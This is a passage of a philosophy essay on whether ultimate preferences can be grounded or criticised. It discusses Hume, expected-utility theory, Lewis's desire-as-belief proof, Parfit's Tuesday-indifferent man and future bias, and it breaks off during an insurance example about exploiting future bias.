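# Whether preferences can be grounded, and what a meta-utility function would have to capture

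## What is being asked when someone calls a preference arbitrary?

People justify most of what they want by pointing to something else they want. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume follows one such justification to its end. A man exercises because he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thinks he could never have one. Philosophers of practical reason have long asked whether anything can justify or correct the preferences at the end of such chains. The question also matters to decision theory, the formal study of how choices should fit with beliefs and desires, because decision theorists take an agent's preferences as their starting point.

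The difficulty is a regress. If a preference needs a reason, and the reason is always another preference, then that one needs a reason too. The regress seems to have four possible outcomes.

The chain might have no end. Hume dismisses this, saying that there cannot be "a progress in infinitum" of things desired for the sake of other things. He gives no argument there, but one is easy to supply. If exercise is worth wanting only because health is, and health only because some third thing is, then each item gets its worth from the next, and no item in an endless series has worth of its own. Besides, a finite mind probably does not have infinitely many preferences.

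The chain might also loop. Hume gives the man a second line of answers, in which he wants health so that he can work, work so that he can earn money, and money because it buys pleasure. If he instead wanted the money to pay for his gym, the chain would lead back to exercise. Each step would be a good reason for the one before it, but someone wondering whether to enter the loop would find no reason in it to do so. Earlier in the appendix, Hume mocks an opponent for reasoning in a circle by deriving moral relations from a rule of right and then deriving the rule from moral relations. A defender of the loop could reply that a person's preferences form a large web, and that mutual support across a web counts for more than mutual support among four items.

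Or the chain of reasons might stop, leaving the man with nothing more to say. This could mean that nothing justifies his hatred of pain. It could also mean that his hatred is fully justified and needs no further support, because what pain is like is reason enough to avoid it. The conversation alone can't show which is true, since he would fall silent in either case.

Hume's wording is somewhat ambiguous. He writes that something must be "desirable on its own account", which suggests that it supports itself, but adds that this is because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection", which suggests that it depends on human psychology. A little later he traces taste, by which he means the capacity to feel approval and dislike, to the internal constitution of animals. This explains where the feelings come from but does not settle whether they are justified.

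### Ultimate and instrumental preferences

A preference here is an agent's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that one thing simply is better than another, and comparative because it relates two things, unlike calling something "good" or "desired". The agent also makes this ranking all things considered. Someone choosing a design for a building may rank the candidates one way for cost, another for fire safety and a third for looks. The entry calls these partial preferences, and her total preference is the ranking she reaches after taking them all into account.

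An ultimate preference is one that the agent does not hold for the sake of any other. Many writers call such preferences "intrinsic" or "terminal". All other preferences are instrumental. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, illustrates the distinction with a small numerical model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). A man's sister has pneumonia. He assigns a value of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and he believes that she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. Giving the drug therefore has an expected value of 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would prefer to withhold it, although the values he assigns to her life and death would be the same. Instrumental preferences depend on beliefs about what leads to what, so a critic can attack them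 by correcting those beliefs, but cannot attack an ultimate preference in this way.

The obvious definition has a flaw, which *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* also addresses. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would not save her. His wish that she live therefore depends on consequences, which could make it seem instrumental. Yudkowsky answers this by attaching values to whole outcomes, such as "she lives and the Earth survives" and "she lives and the Earth is destroyed." The man can then value her life for its own sake, as an ultimate preference, while valuing other things more.

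It can also be hard to tell which preferences are ultimate. Hume's man wants health for two reasons, one ending in the avoidance of pain and the other in pleasure, and he might also want it partly for itself. Yudkowsky thinks that people mostly do not know where their values came from and can find out only through error-prone introspection, such as asking whether they would still want X if it no longer led to Y. This slightly weakens Hume's example, because a man who runs out of answers may still have reasons he does not know about.

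### Three questions and three complaints

Someone who asks why the man hates pain could be asking any of three questions. She may want to know what caused the hatred, which could be explained by nerves, upbringing or natural selection. She may want to know what justifies it, and a reason that counts in favour of hating pain over welcoming it is called a ground. Or she may want to know what makes it true that he hates pain, which could be a feeling, a judgement, or just a pattern in what he chooses.

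An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. If biologists fully explained how human beings came to hate pain, a person could still wonder whether he ought to mind it so much. Learning that a preference came from someone's upbringing also doesn't show that nothing supports it, though people do draw that conclusion. Most people believe that seven times eight is fifty-six because they were drilled in school, and that doesn't undermine the belief. To infer from a preference's cause that it has no ground, one needs a further premise, perhaps that the person would have had the preference whether or not there was any reason for it.

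It is easy to confuse having a preference with having a ground for it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences says that we rarely take "Because I preferred to do this" as giving a reason for a choice. That answer reports the preference without supporting it. A woman who wants her living room pink rather than grey gives a somewhat better answer if she says that she prefers pink to grey in general, because she names a property she likes, and the liking applies to more than this one room. But that is still a preference, and the questioner can ask what grounds it.

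The word "arbitrary" adds to the confusion because people use it to make three different complaints. They may mean that the preference is contingent, and that the person would have wanted something else with different genes or parents. They may mean that it is groundless, so no reason supports it. Or they may mean that it is beyond criticism, so nobody could show that the person is mistaken in having it.

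Calling a preference arbitrary can mean that it is contingent, that it is groundless, or that it is not open to criticism. If a woman in London prefers to drive on the left, her preference is arbitrary only in the first sense. It is contingent because she would have preferred the right if she had learned to drive in Paris. But she has a reason for it, since everyone around her keeps left and she wants to avoid a crash. It is also open to criticism, because if she still preferred the left when driving in France, a passenger could point out that traffic there keeps right.

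Her preference is instrumental, so the case is easy. The senses of "arbitrary" are harder to separate for ultimate preferences, but they are still distinct. Hatred of pain is barely contingent for creatures with human bodies, yet on Hume's account it is groundless. A groundless preference can also be open to criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She may have no reason for any of these preferences except taste, but many decision theorists would say she is wrong to hold all three, because a dealer could charge her a little for each swap and lead her back to the stamp she started with.

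There are also two ways a preference can be beyond criticism. Either no reasons apply to it, so a critic has nothing to appeal to, or reasons do apply and all of them support it. Hume thinks reason cannot account for the hatred of pain at all. A philosopher who holds that pain is bad in itself would say the hatred is beyond criticism because it is correct. Both could agree, for opposite reasons, that nobody should try to argue the man out of it.

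### What a utility function records

Decision theorists mostly study how an agent's preferences fit together rather than what grounds them. Their main tool is the utility function, which represents the agent's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and A ~ B means that the agent ranks them equally. A function u represents the ranking when, for all outcomes A and B, u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≽ B.

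Economists before the twentieth century largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and they explained a preference by the greater pleasure a person expected from one of the options. According to the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and preference gradually took over as the basic notion. In the modern usage, utility numbers are derived from preferences, so saying that someone prefers tea to water because tea has more utility for her doesn't explain her preference, since the higher number only records that she prefers tea.

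If we know only that someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the utility scores we assign to the drinks represent only that order. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the ranking, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. The usual way to find out where coffee falls between water and tea is to ask the person about gambles.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when this method succeeds. Their theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives in full, is about lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Let pL + (1 − p)N stand for a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise, where L and N may be outcomes or further lotteries. The theorem uses four rules:

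- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is some probability p for which M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above zero. Mixing the same third thing into both sides leaves their order alone.

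An agent's preferences obey all four rules if and only if there is a function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M ⇔ Σ pₖu(Oₖ) ≥ Σ qₖu(Oₖ),

where L yields outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ and M yields it with probability qₖ. The sums are expected utilities, averages of the outcomes' scores weighted by how likely each outcome is. In words, whoever obeys the rules ranks gambles as if by expected utility, and whoever ranks gambles in that way obeys the rules.

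The rules can be disputed. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough chance of death for ten dollars, but many people say they would accept none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Suppose, then, that the drinker obeys the rules, and that a coffee for certain is exactly as good to her as a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. Put water at 0 and tea at 1. Coffee must have the same score as the gamble, so

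u(coffee) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

That one answer determines many of her other choices. She will choose coffee over an even chance of tea or water (expected utility 0.5), but she will give up the coffee for an 80% chance of tea (0.8). She will also prefer a 40% chance of tea (0.4) to a 50% chance of coffee (0.35), with water otherwise in both cases.

The choice of 0 and 1 was free. If we multiply every score by 4 and add 1, water gets 1, tea gets 5 and coffee gets 3.8, and these numbers represent her preferences exactly as well. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences through expected utility, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. On both utility scales, coffee is seven tenths of the way from water to tea. The 0.7 doesn't mean that coffee is 70% as good as tea, since on the second scale that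 ratio is 76%.

For the same reason, the scores can't be compared between people. Two people could give identical answers about every gamble, and so have the same utility function, even if one loves tea and hates water while the other hardly cares which she gets.

The theorem also leaves open where the drinker's preferences come from. The 0.7 would be the same whether she acquired her liking for tea from her parents or from an advertisement. It would also be the same whether she wants coffee for its taste or to stay awake, so one cannot tell from the number which of her preferences are ultimate. The function can exist whether or not anything in her head corresponds to it.

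The theorem does not imply that her preferences are good. If a ranking obeys the four rules, the reversed ranking obeys them too, with −u as its utility function. Hume's man avoids sickness because he hates pain. Suppose another man seeks sickness because he loves pain, and his choices among gambles also obey the rules. Both men maximise expected utility. If the second man is mistaken, he is mistaken about pain, and the four rules have no bearing on whether anyone can be mistaken in that way.

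## Can reason find fault with a preference that rests on no other?

A man who loves pain and a man who hates it can both obey the four rules of expected utility. If one of them is mistaken, something besides those rules must show it, and the natural candidate is reason. Hume argues that reason cannot show it in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

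### Hume's two arguments

Hume first considers what moves people to act. He thinks reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to learn how much he owes, but he pays because he wants to clear the debt. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another moves a person to act only if she already cares about one of them. Hume infers that reason alone never gives anyone an impulse to act. He also holds that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, so reason alone cannot do that either. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

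Even if this is right, it shows only that reasoning can't overcome a passion. The passion may still be at fault, and we may still be able to recognize the fault by reasoning, just as a spectator can recognize a foul she can't stop.

Hume's second argument bears more directly on fault. It has two premises:

1. Something is contrary to reason only if it is false, meaning that it represents something and gets it wrong.
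2. A passion represents nothing.

It follows that no passion is contrary to reason. Hume's "passions" include desires and aversions as well as emotions, so the conclusion covers preferences too. He supports the second premise by saying that a passion is an "original existence" and not a copy of anything else. Being angry, he says, no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

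Hume allows two criticisms. A passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or a person may choose means that will not achieve his end. Someone may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and the longing stops when he learns that it doesn't. Hume adds that, strictly, the fault in such cases lies in the judgement and not in the passion.

The criticism about means cannot apply to an ultimate preference, but the criticism about false belief sometimes can. Suppose a man is devoted to a friend he knows only through letters, and cares about her for her own sake. If the letters turn out to be a hoax, his devotion depended on the false belief that she existed, even though it was never a means to anything else.

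Hume also claims, too optimistically, that passions give way as soon as we see the error behind them. Many people know that house spiders are harmless and fear them anyway. On his account, reason cannot fault such a fear because it no longer rests on a false belief. This is strange, since reason could fault the same fear before the belief was corrected.

Where neither criticism applies, reason can "neither justify nor condemn" the passion. Hume says a man does not go against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or if he chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. Hume says the same of a man who prefers what he admits is his lesser good to his greater good, which means that reason does not even require prudence.

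Hume does not recommend any of these preferences. If we cannot use reason to condemn the man who would let the world end, we cannot use it to justify the man who would accept the scratch either. Other people may still loathe the first man's preference and try to stop him, but on this view they condemn him because of their feelings.

Both of Hume's premises are open to doubt. One is that passions refer to nothing. This seems wrong, because people are usually angry at someone, about something, and a preference for health is about health. The other is that reason can find fault only with what is false. But a man who believes for no reason that his train is late is unreasonable even if it is late, so a belief can be criticized for lacking support as well as for being false. Hume would need a further argument to show that preferences cannot have or lack support.

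### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Humeans today usually replace the claim that desires represent nothing with the weaker claim that desires and beliefs differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the shopper's list and he has put margarine in his basket, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter", the detective should correct his record. A belief has to match the world, as the detective's record has to match the basket, whereas the world has to match a desire, as the basket has to match the shopping list.

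A desire can be about something without representing it as already the case, which answers the obvious objection to Hume that desires are about things. A sick man's desire for health is about health, but it does not represent him as healthy, so his sickness does not make the desire false.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, explains direction of fit by what beliefs and desires tend to do. A woman's belief that there is milk in the fridge tends to disappear when she looks and sees none, while her desire for milk tends to persist and lead her to go to the shop. Smith then argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that such a state is a desire. He concludes that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

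Critics object that the last step assumes what Smith should prove. Anti-Humeans such as Mark Platts and John McDowell, as Smith (1989) describes them, hold that cognitive states can motivate by themselves. For example, a woman might believe that her neighbour needs help, and that state of mind might lead her to help him. The state has to fit the world, since it would disappear if she found him well, but it also leads her to change the world. By Smith's test it seems to be both a belief and a desire. A Humean who replies that no single state can be both has assumed the point in dispute. Pettit (1987), in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, complained that Smith had missed the central issue and had given no argument that would settle it for the Humean.

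A better reply is that someone can believe an act would be good without wanting to do it. A depressed man may still believe it would be good to ring his brother but have no wish to. This is fair evidence that belief and desire are separate states in human beings. An anti-Humean can answer that depression has made the man less rational, and that a fully rational person with his belief would want to ring.

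Smith can accept that answer. He separates motivating reasons from normative ones, which he describes as norms for an agent's beliefs, desires or actions. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, quote him as allowing that reason might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. So the Humean theory of motivation could be true even if some ultimate preferences were irrational.

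Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean thesis, that reasoning can change a desire only if the premises include another desire. If he is right, nobody could use facts alone to reason a man out of an ultimate love of pain. But this too is a claim about what reasoning can bring about. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) proposes understanding direction of fit in normative terms, which would make it a difference in the standards that apply to beliefs and desires. If truth is the standard for beliefs, it remains open whether desires have their own standard.

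### Could wanting something be believing it good?

Hume's argument would fail if a desire were a belief that something is good, because beliefs can be false and desires could then be false too. This account of desire is implausible as a description of everyone, because people often want things they consider worthless or bad. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, calls an agent who acts intentionally only when he sees something desirable in the action "a square". The account might still be true of rational people.

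David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) starts from an example that seems to favour the idea. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good all things considered. Your belief seems to have overruled your desire. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moved you without enthusiasm. Hume says much the same about calm passions, which people mistake for reason because they hardly feel them.

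Lewis then tries to refute the rival view. Let A be some proposition, such as "the council builds the museum", and let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A would be good. P(A°) is the probability that a person gives to A°, and V(A) is how much she values A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for any rational person and any A,

V(A) = P(A°).

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) reports that Lewis came to think the algebra in his original proof "needlessly complicated". In 1996 he gave a simpler proof, which needs two more assumptions. One is the usual rule for learning from evidence, that when a person learns something, she rules out the possibilities in which it is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. The other, invariance, is that learning that A is true does not change how much she values A.

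Suppose she learns A. The thesis must still hold, so her new value for A equals her new probability for A°, which is P(A° | A), the probability of A° given A. By invariance, her new value for A equals the old one, which was P(A°). Therefore

P(A° | A) = P(A°).

In other words, A and A° must be independent, so learning whether the council will build the museum cannot change how likely she thinks it is that the museum would be good. The problem arises because A and A° must remain independent whatever else she learns.

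Suppose she gives A and A° a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. A reliable friend then tells her that either the council will build the museum or it will miss out on something good, so she learns that at least one of A and A° is true.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
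| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that the museum would be good is now 2/3. But the museum is good in only one of the two possibilities in which the council builds it, so the probability that it would be good given that it is built is still 1/2. Its being good is therefore no longer independent of its being built. The desire-as-belief thesis implies that she should value the museum at 2/3 now, and at 1/2 once she learns that it will be built. But invariance implies that learning this should not change how much she values it.

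Hájek and Pettit point out that the same kind of argument works against slightly looser versions of the thesis, in which value only has to be close to the probability of goodness, or proportional to it. If each proposition starts at 1%, for instance, the friend's news raises the probability that the museum would be good to about 50%, but the probability that it would be good given that it is built remains 1%. There are exceptions, such as a person already certain that the museum would be good. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion.

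### What survives of the result

The mathematics is correct, so a defender of desire-as-belief has to give up an assumption or change the thesis.

Invariance is one assumption open to challenge. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a proposition is usually read as how welcome the news of it would be. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that invariance fails on this reading. Suppose someone thinks surviving the day is 100 units better than dying, and set the value of no news at 0. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving, the news that she will survive is worth 10 and the news that she will die is worth −90, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0. At a 99% chance, the values are 1 and −99. Once she is certain she will survive, the news that she will is worth nothing. The value of survival has fallen, yet she still thinks surviving is 100 units better than dying.

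Invariance less clearly fails if V measures how good an outcome is rather than how welcome the news of it would be. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* attributes the assumption to Jeffrey and to the decision theorist James Joyce. Lewis defended it by considering possibilities so detailed that they include the truth about what is good. He wrote that if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer, that would be good, and that his actual opinion of pain affects only how probable he finds the case. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that his defence requires each such possibility to include a claim about its own goodness, and that an anti-Humean need not believe such propositions exist.

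Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis need not lead to contradiction even with invariance. They divide each possible world into a complete set of non-evaluative facts and a complete set of evaluative ones, and multiply the probabilities of the two parts to get the probability of the world. If A is purely non-evaluative and A° purely evaluative, the two are independent, and they remain so after learning any further non-evaluative facts. The friend's remark about the museum caused trouble because it mixed evaluative and non-evaluative content.

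The drawback is that the thesis becomes narrower. Whether a museum would be good depends partly on how many people would visit it, so "the museum would be good" is not purely evaluative. Bradley and List think the thesis is most defensible when A is a complete description of the non-evaluative facts. That may be enough for an ultimate preference, since a critic of the man who loves pain can describe his situation as fully as she likes and then ask whether it is good.

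Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changes the formula instead. As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, sets it out, Price's proposal is that

V(A) = P(A° | A).

A person should value the museum by how likely it is to be good if the council builds it. In the example, that probability is 1/2 before the friend speaks and stays the same both afterwards and once she learns that the museum will be built, so invariance holds. This also seems closer to what people ask themselves when they wonder whether to want something.

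Lewis replied that Price's view was a different one, which he took to say that a person values A according to how probable A makes G, the proposition that something objectively good happens. Any two rational people with the same beliefs would then have the same desires. Lewis called this "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", but, as Campbell notes, he did not try to refute it. Lewis's proof therefore gives Hume only limited support, because it does not refute the view that there is one objective good every rational person wants, and on that view the man who loves pain may well be irrational. Campbell thinks the formula allows each person to replace G with a yardstick of her own. In that case the formula would not, by itself, give anyone grounds to criticise the man's yardstick.

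Hájek and Pettit propose another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. His proof treats A° as the same proposition before and after a person learns something. If what she means by "good" depends on her own state of mind, A° can change when her mind does, and the proof fails. On one such theory, "the museum would be good" means "I approve of the museum". Lewis thought this reply too easy, because some proposition will nearly always have the probability needed to match a given value. The reply also seems to make disagreement impossible, since if I say I approve and you say you don't, we may both be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they have similar minds can take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

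Such a theory would save desire-as-belief, but desire-as-belief would then lose most of its interest for Hume's question. If calling pain good only means approving of it, the man who loves pain is correct in believing that pain is good. But Hájek and Pettit also consider theories on which the right act is the one with the most expected goodness, given the agent's own probabilities. On these theories, what is right depends on her beliefs, but what is good can still be independent of her, so she could be wrong about what is good.

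The simple thesis has a further problem that does not depend on Lewis's proof. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are, say, 95% certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so its value should be about 1.9, but no probability exceeds 1. The thesis fails because it accounts for how sure you are that something is good but not for how good it is.

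In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had already proposed the natural repair, that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. If saving one friend has a 95% chance of being worth 10 units and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected goodness is 9.5, and saving both can come to 19. Broome argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. Both can accept it because a Humean can take the goodness of an outcome for a person to be how well it satisfies the person's considered desires, while an anti-Humean can take it to be something those desires ought to track.

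### How much this gives the Humean

Lewis's result rules out one precise theory, in which a fixed proposition about goodness matches each desire, invariance holds, and the person may learn anything. It doesn't show that desires can be criticized only by appeal to other desires.

The Humean's best point, a more modest one, is that no further non-evaluative fact will show that the man who loves pain is wrong if he loves it for its own sake and already knows everything about nerves, injuries and his own future. His preference was never a claim about those facts, so critics can't refute him, as they often try to, by reciting what pain does to the body.

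He could still be at fault in other ways. There might be a truth about whether pain is bad, and a rational person might have to care about it. Hume's premises exclude this only if no such truth can make a passion correct or mistaken, and neither the comparison with being five feet tall nor direction of fit establishes that. This person's love of pain might also conflict with his other preferences, or it might fade if he dwelt vividly on what he knows, the kind of test the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed for desires. A Humean can accept some of these criticisms by widening what counts as reason, but then gives up Hume's claim that reason can object only to falsehood.

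## Are some ultimate preferences mistaken whatever the agent thinks?

Realists about value believe that some things are worth preferring whatever anyone's attitudes are. They think there is a truth about whether pain is bad, so a man who loves pain could be wrong about it. Humeans won't grant a premise from which this follows, so realists argue mostly from examples, hoping that we will find a verdict about an example harder to give up than Hume's theory. Three of these examples, each about an imaginary man, come up repeatedly, and each supports a different claim.

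### Mud, radios and Tuesdays

Anscombe, who invented the shopper and the detective, also imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. In *Intention* (1957), he doesn't want it for anything and can't say what would be good about having it. Anscombe doubts that we can understand him as wanting it at all, rather than accusing him of wanting the wrong thing, because she thinks a person who wants something must see it as desirable in some respect. He could satisfy her by saying he likes the feel of mud.

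If Anscombe is right, nobody has an ultimate preference that looks pointless to the person who has it. A Humean can accept this, because it concerns only how the man sees the mud, and he might see it wrongly. Her claim is also open to doubt. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, simply because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". Either liking the idea is enough for seeing it as desirable, in which case Anscombe's requirement excludes very little, or people can want things without meeting her requirement.

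In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who has an urge to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. Quinn thinks the urge gives him no reason at all to turn on a radio, and he uses the example against the view that a desire gives a person a reason just by disposing him to act. The urge fits Smith's description of a desire, since it tends to persist until the man has changed the world to match it. A decision theorist could give him a utility function that scores 1 when a radio is on and 0 when it is off.

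A Humean can reply that ordinary desires involve more than a disposition to act. People enjoy thinking about what they want, look forward to it and feel disappointed if they don't get it. If Quinn's radio man did all this, he would resemble an eccentric hobbyist, and it would be less strange to say that he had a reason to turn on radios. If this reply is right, though, the thin account of desire that explains motivation doesn't also explain reasons. The example still doesn't show that anyone's preference is mistaken, because a man can lack a reason to turn on radios without having a reason to leave them off.

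Parfit describes a man who seems to prefer something he has reason to avoid. The man cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Parfit says that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and that this is irrational.

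The man has no false beliefs and makes no mistake about means, so neither of Hume's criticisms applies. His preferences at any one time can also be consistent. We could represent them with a utility function that subtracts points for pain on any day except a future Tuesday. If he is irrational, then obeying the rules of expected utility isn't enough to make someone rational.

Parfit does not extend this criticism to simple likes and dislikes. He loves cold showers, which other people hate, and many people can't bear the squeak of chalk, but he thinks none of these reactions is irrational. He thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible for preferences between pains or between pleasures. If the man who loves pain enjoys the sensations that others hate, he is like someone who enjoys cold showers. But if he wants sensations he will intensely dislike while he has them, and isn't doing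 penance or trying to toughen himself, Parfit expects most of us to call that desire irrational.

Two more of Parfit's examples help show what he thinks is wrong with ignoring Tuesdays. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, since he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to disaster victims who live within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit says a person who cares about nobody else may be deplorable without being irrational, but this much kinder man is irrational. He objects that both men draw a line where nothing relevant changes.

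But we need a way to tell which differences are relevant. A mother cares more about her own daughter than about an equally lovable stranger, and few people deny that "she is mine" is a reason. A Humean could say that this fact matters because mothers care about it, and that Tuesdays would matter in the same way to someone who cared about Tuesdays. The two preferences have the same logical form, so Parfit has to rely on our judgement that being one's child is a reason and being on a Tuesday is not.

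### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street, a leading critic of realism, argues that this judgement weakens when we imagine the man in detail (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009). Richard Yetter Chappell replied the same year in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*.

Chappell reports that Street sees two ways to fill in the story. Perhaps the man starts to care about Tuesday pain when Tuesday begins at midnight. On Monday he arranges the operation and tries to make sure he can't escape it, and on Tuesday he tries to escape. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday, and we may be reacting to what one agent does to the other. Alternatively, he may not mind Tuesday pain even while he feels it. This man, whom Street calls Indy, is detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and does not suffer from it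 in the ordinary way. He is strange, but it seems quite sensible for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell replies that Indy's pain may be less bad on Tuesdays than on other days. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference may depend on how the pain feels, with the date mattering only as a sign of that. Chappell thinks the real test case is a man who discounts pain on Tuesdays just because they are Tuesdays. If this man believed on a Tuesday that it was Wednesday, his pain would be as agonising as ever.

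Chappell distinguishes the two men by offering a choice. An experience machine will give the man either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays must choose Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and had just not expected to suffer on them until now. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems sensible.

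This is a good reply to Street's use of Indy. Her description makes him seem reasonable by removing most of what was bad about Tuesday pain. But the choice does not prove that someone who picks Tuesday is irrational. Chappell says only that he still seems irrational, and Street could answer that we are expressing our own horror of agony. The choice also brings back a complication that Chappell wanted to avoid. The man in the machine will desperately want his suffering to stop. So would Parfit's original man, since Parfit wrote that he cares normally about his pain during every Tuesday. A Humean might say that we are disturbed because the man ignores what he himself will want.

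It isn't clear that a Humean can say this, because the man doesn't care now about what he will want on Tuesday. Parfit later made the problem into a general objection, the Agony Argument. As Sobel (2011) presents it in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, the argument is that we have reasons now to avoid future agony, theories that base reasons on desires can't account for this, and so those theories are false. Sobel accepts that we have such reasons but thinks desires can account for them if we add the principle that a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. On this principle, the man has a reason now to avoid the agony because he will have one when Tuesday comes.

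Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that Sobel's principle is too strong. Suppose you will one day lose your intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. You don't obviously have to start working towards that fortune now. Shemmer also points out that Sobel defends the principle by saying it serves the agent's concerns, but the dispute is over whether her future concerns should count yet. So the principle would let a Humean criticise the Tuesday man, but only by imposing it on him whether or not he cared about it.

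### Preferring pain to be over

People commonly prefer their pain to be in the past rather than the future. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he has already had a painful operation. Patients must stay conscious during it, and the staff make them forget it afterwards. The nurse can't remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered for ten hours. Most people seem to think they would feel the same, although this means preferring a life with nine more hours of agony.

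Philosophers call this future bias. It looks rather like indifference to Tuesdays, since the pain is no milder for being over, but many philosophers think it is rational, and some think it would be irrational to lack it. An obvious defence is that nobody can change the past. Parfit answers that you couldn't change torture that was certain to happen this afternoon either, yet you would still mind it more than torture that was already over.

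*Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) reports the philosopher David Brink's objection that the preference for one's pain to be over is unstable. Before either operation, the patient would choose the short one, but his preference reverses once the long one would be over. The preference is also patchy, since people who have it about their own pain often don't have it about disgrace, or about the pain of someone far away.

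Dougherty had already argued in 2011 that a person with this bias can be exploited if she is also averse to risk. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to decide whether she gets a long operation on Wednesday or a short one on Friday, and she won't find out which until the week is over. Because she is averse to risk, she will pay slightly more than a fair price to move money from the case that seems better to the case that seems worse. On Monday, the long operation seems worse, so she insures against it. By Thursday, the long operation would be past and she would hardly mind it, so she insures against the short one.

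| | If the operation is long | If the operation is short |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's insurance | gains £100 | loses £101 |
| Thursday's insurance | loses £101 | gains £100 |
| Total | loses £1 | loses £1 |

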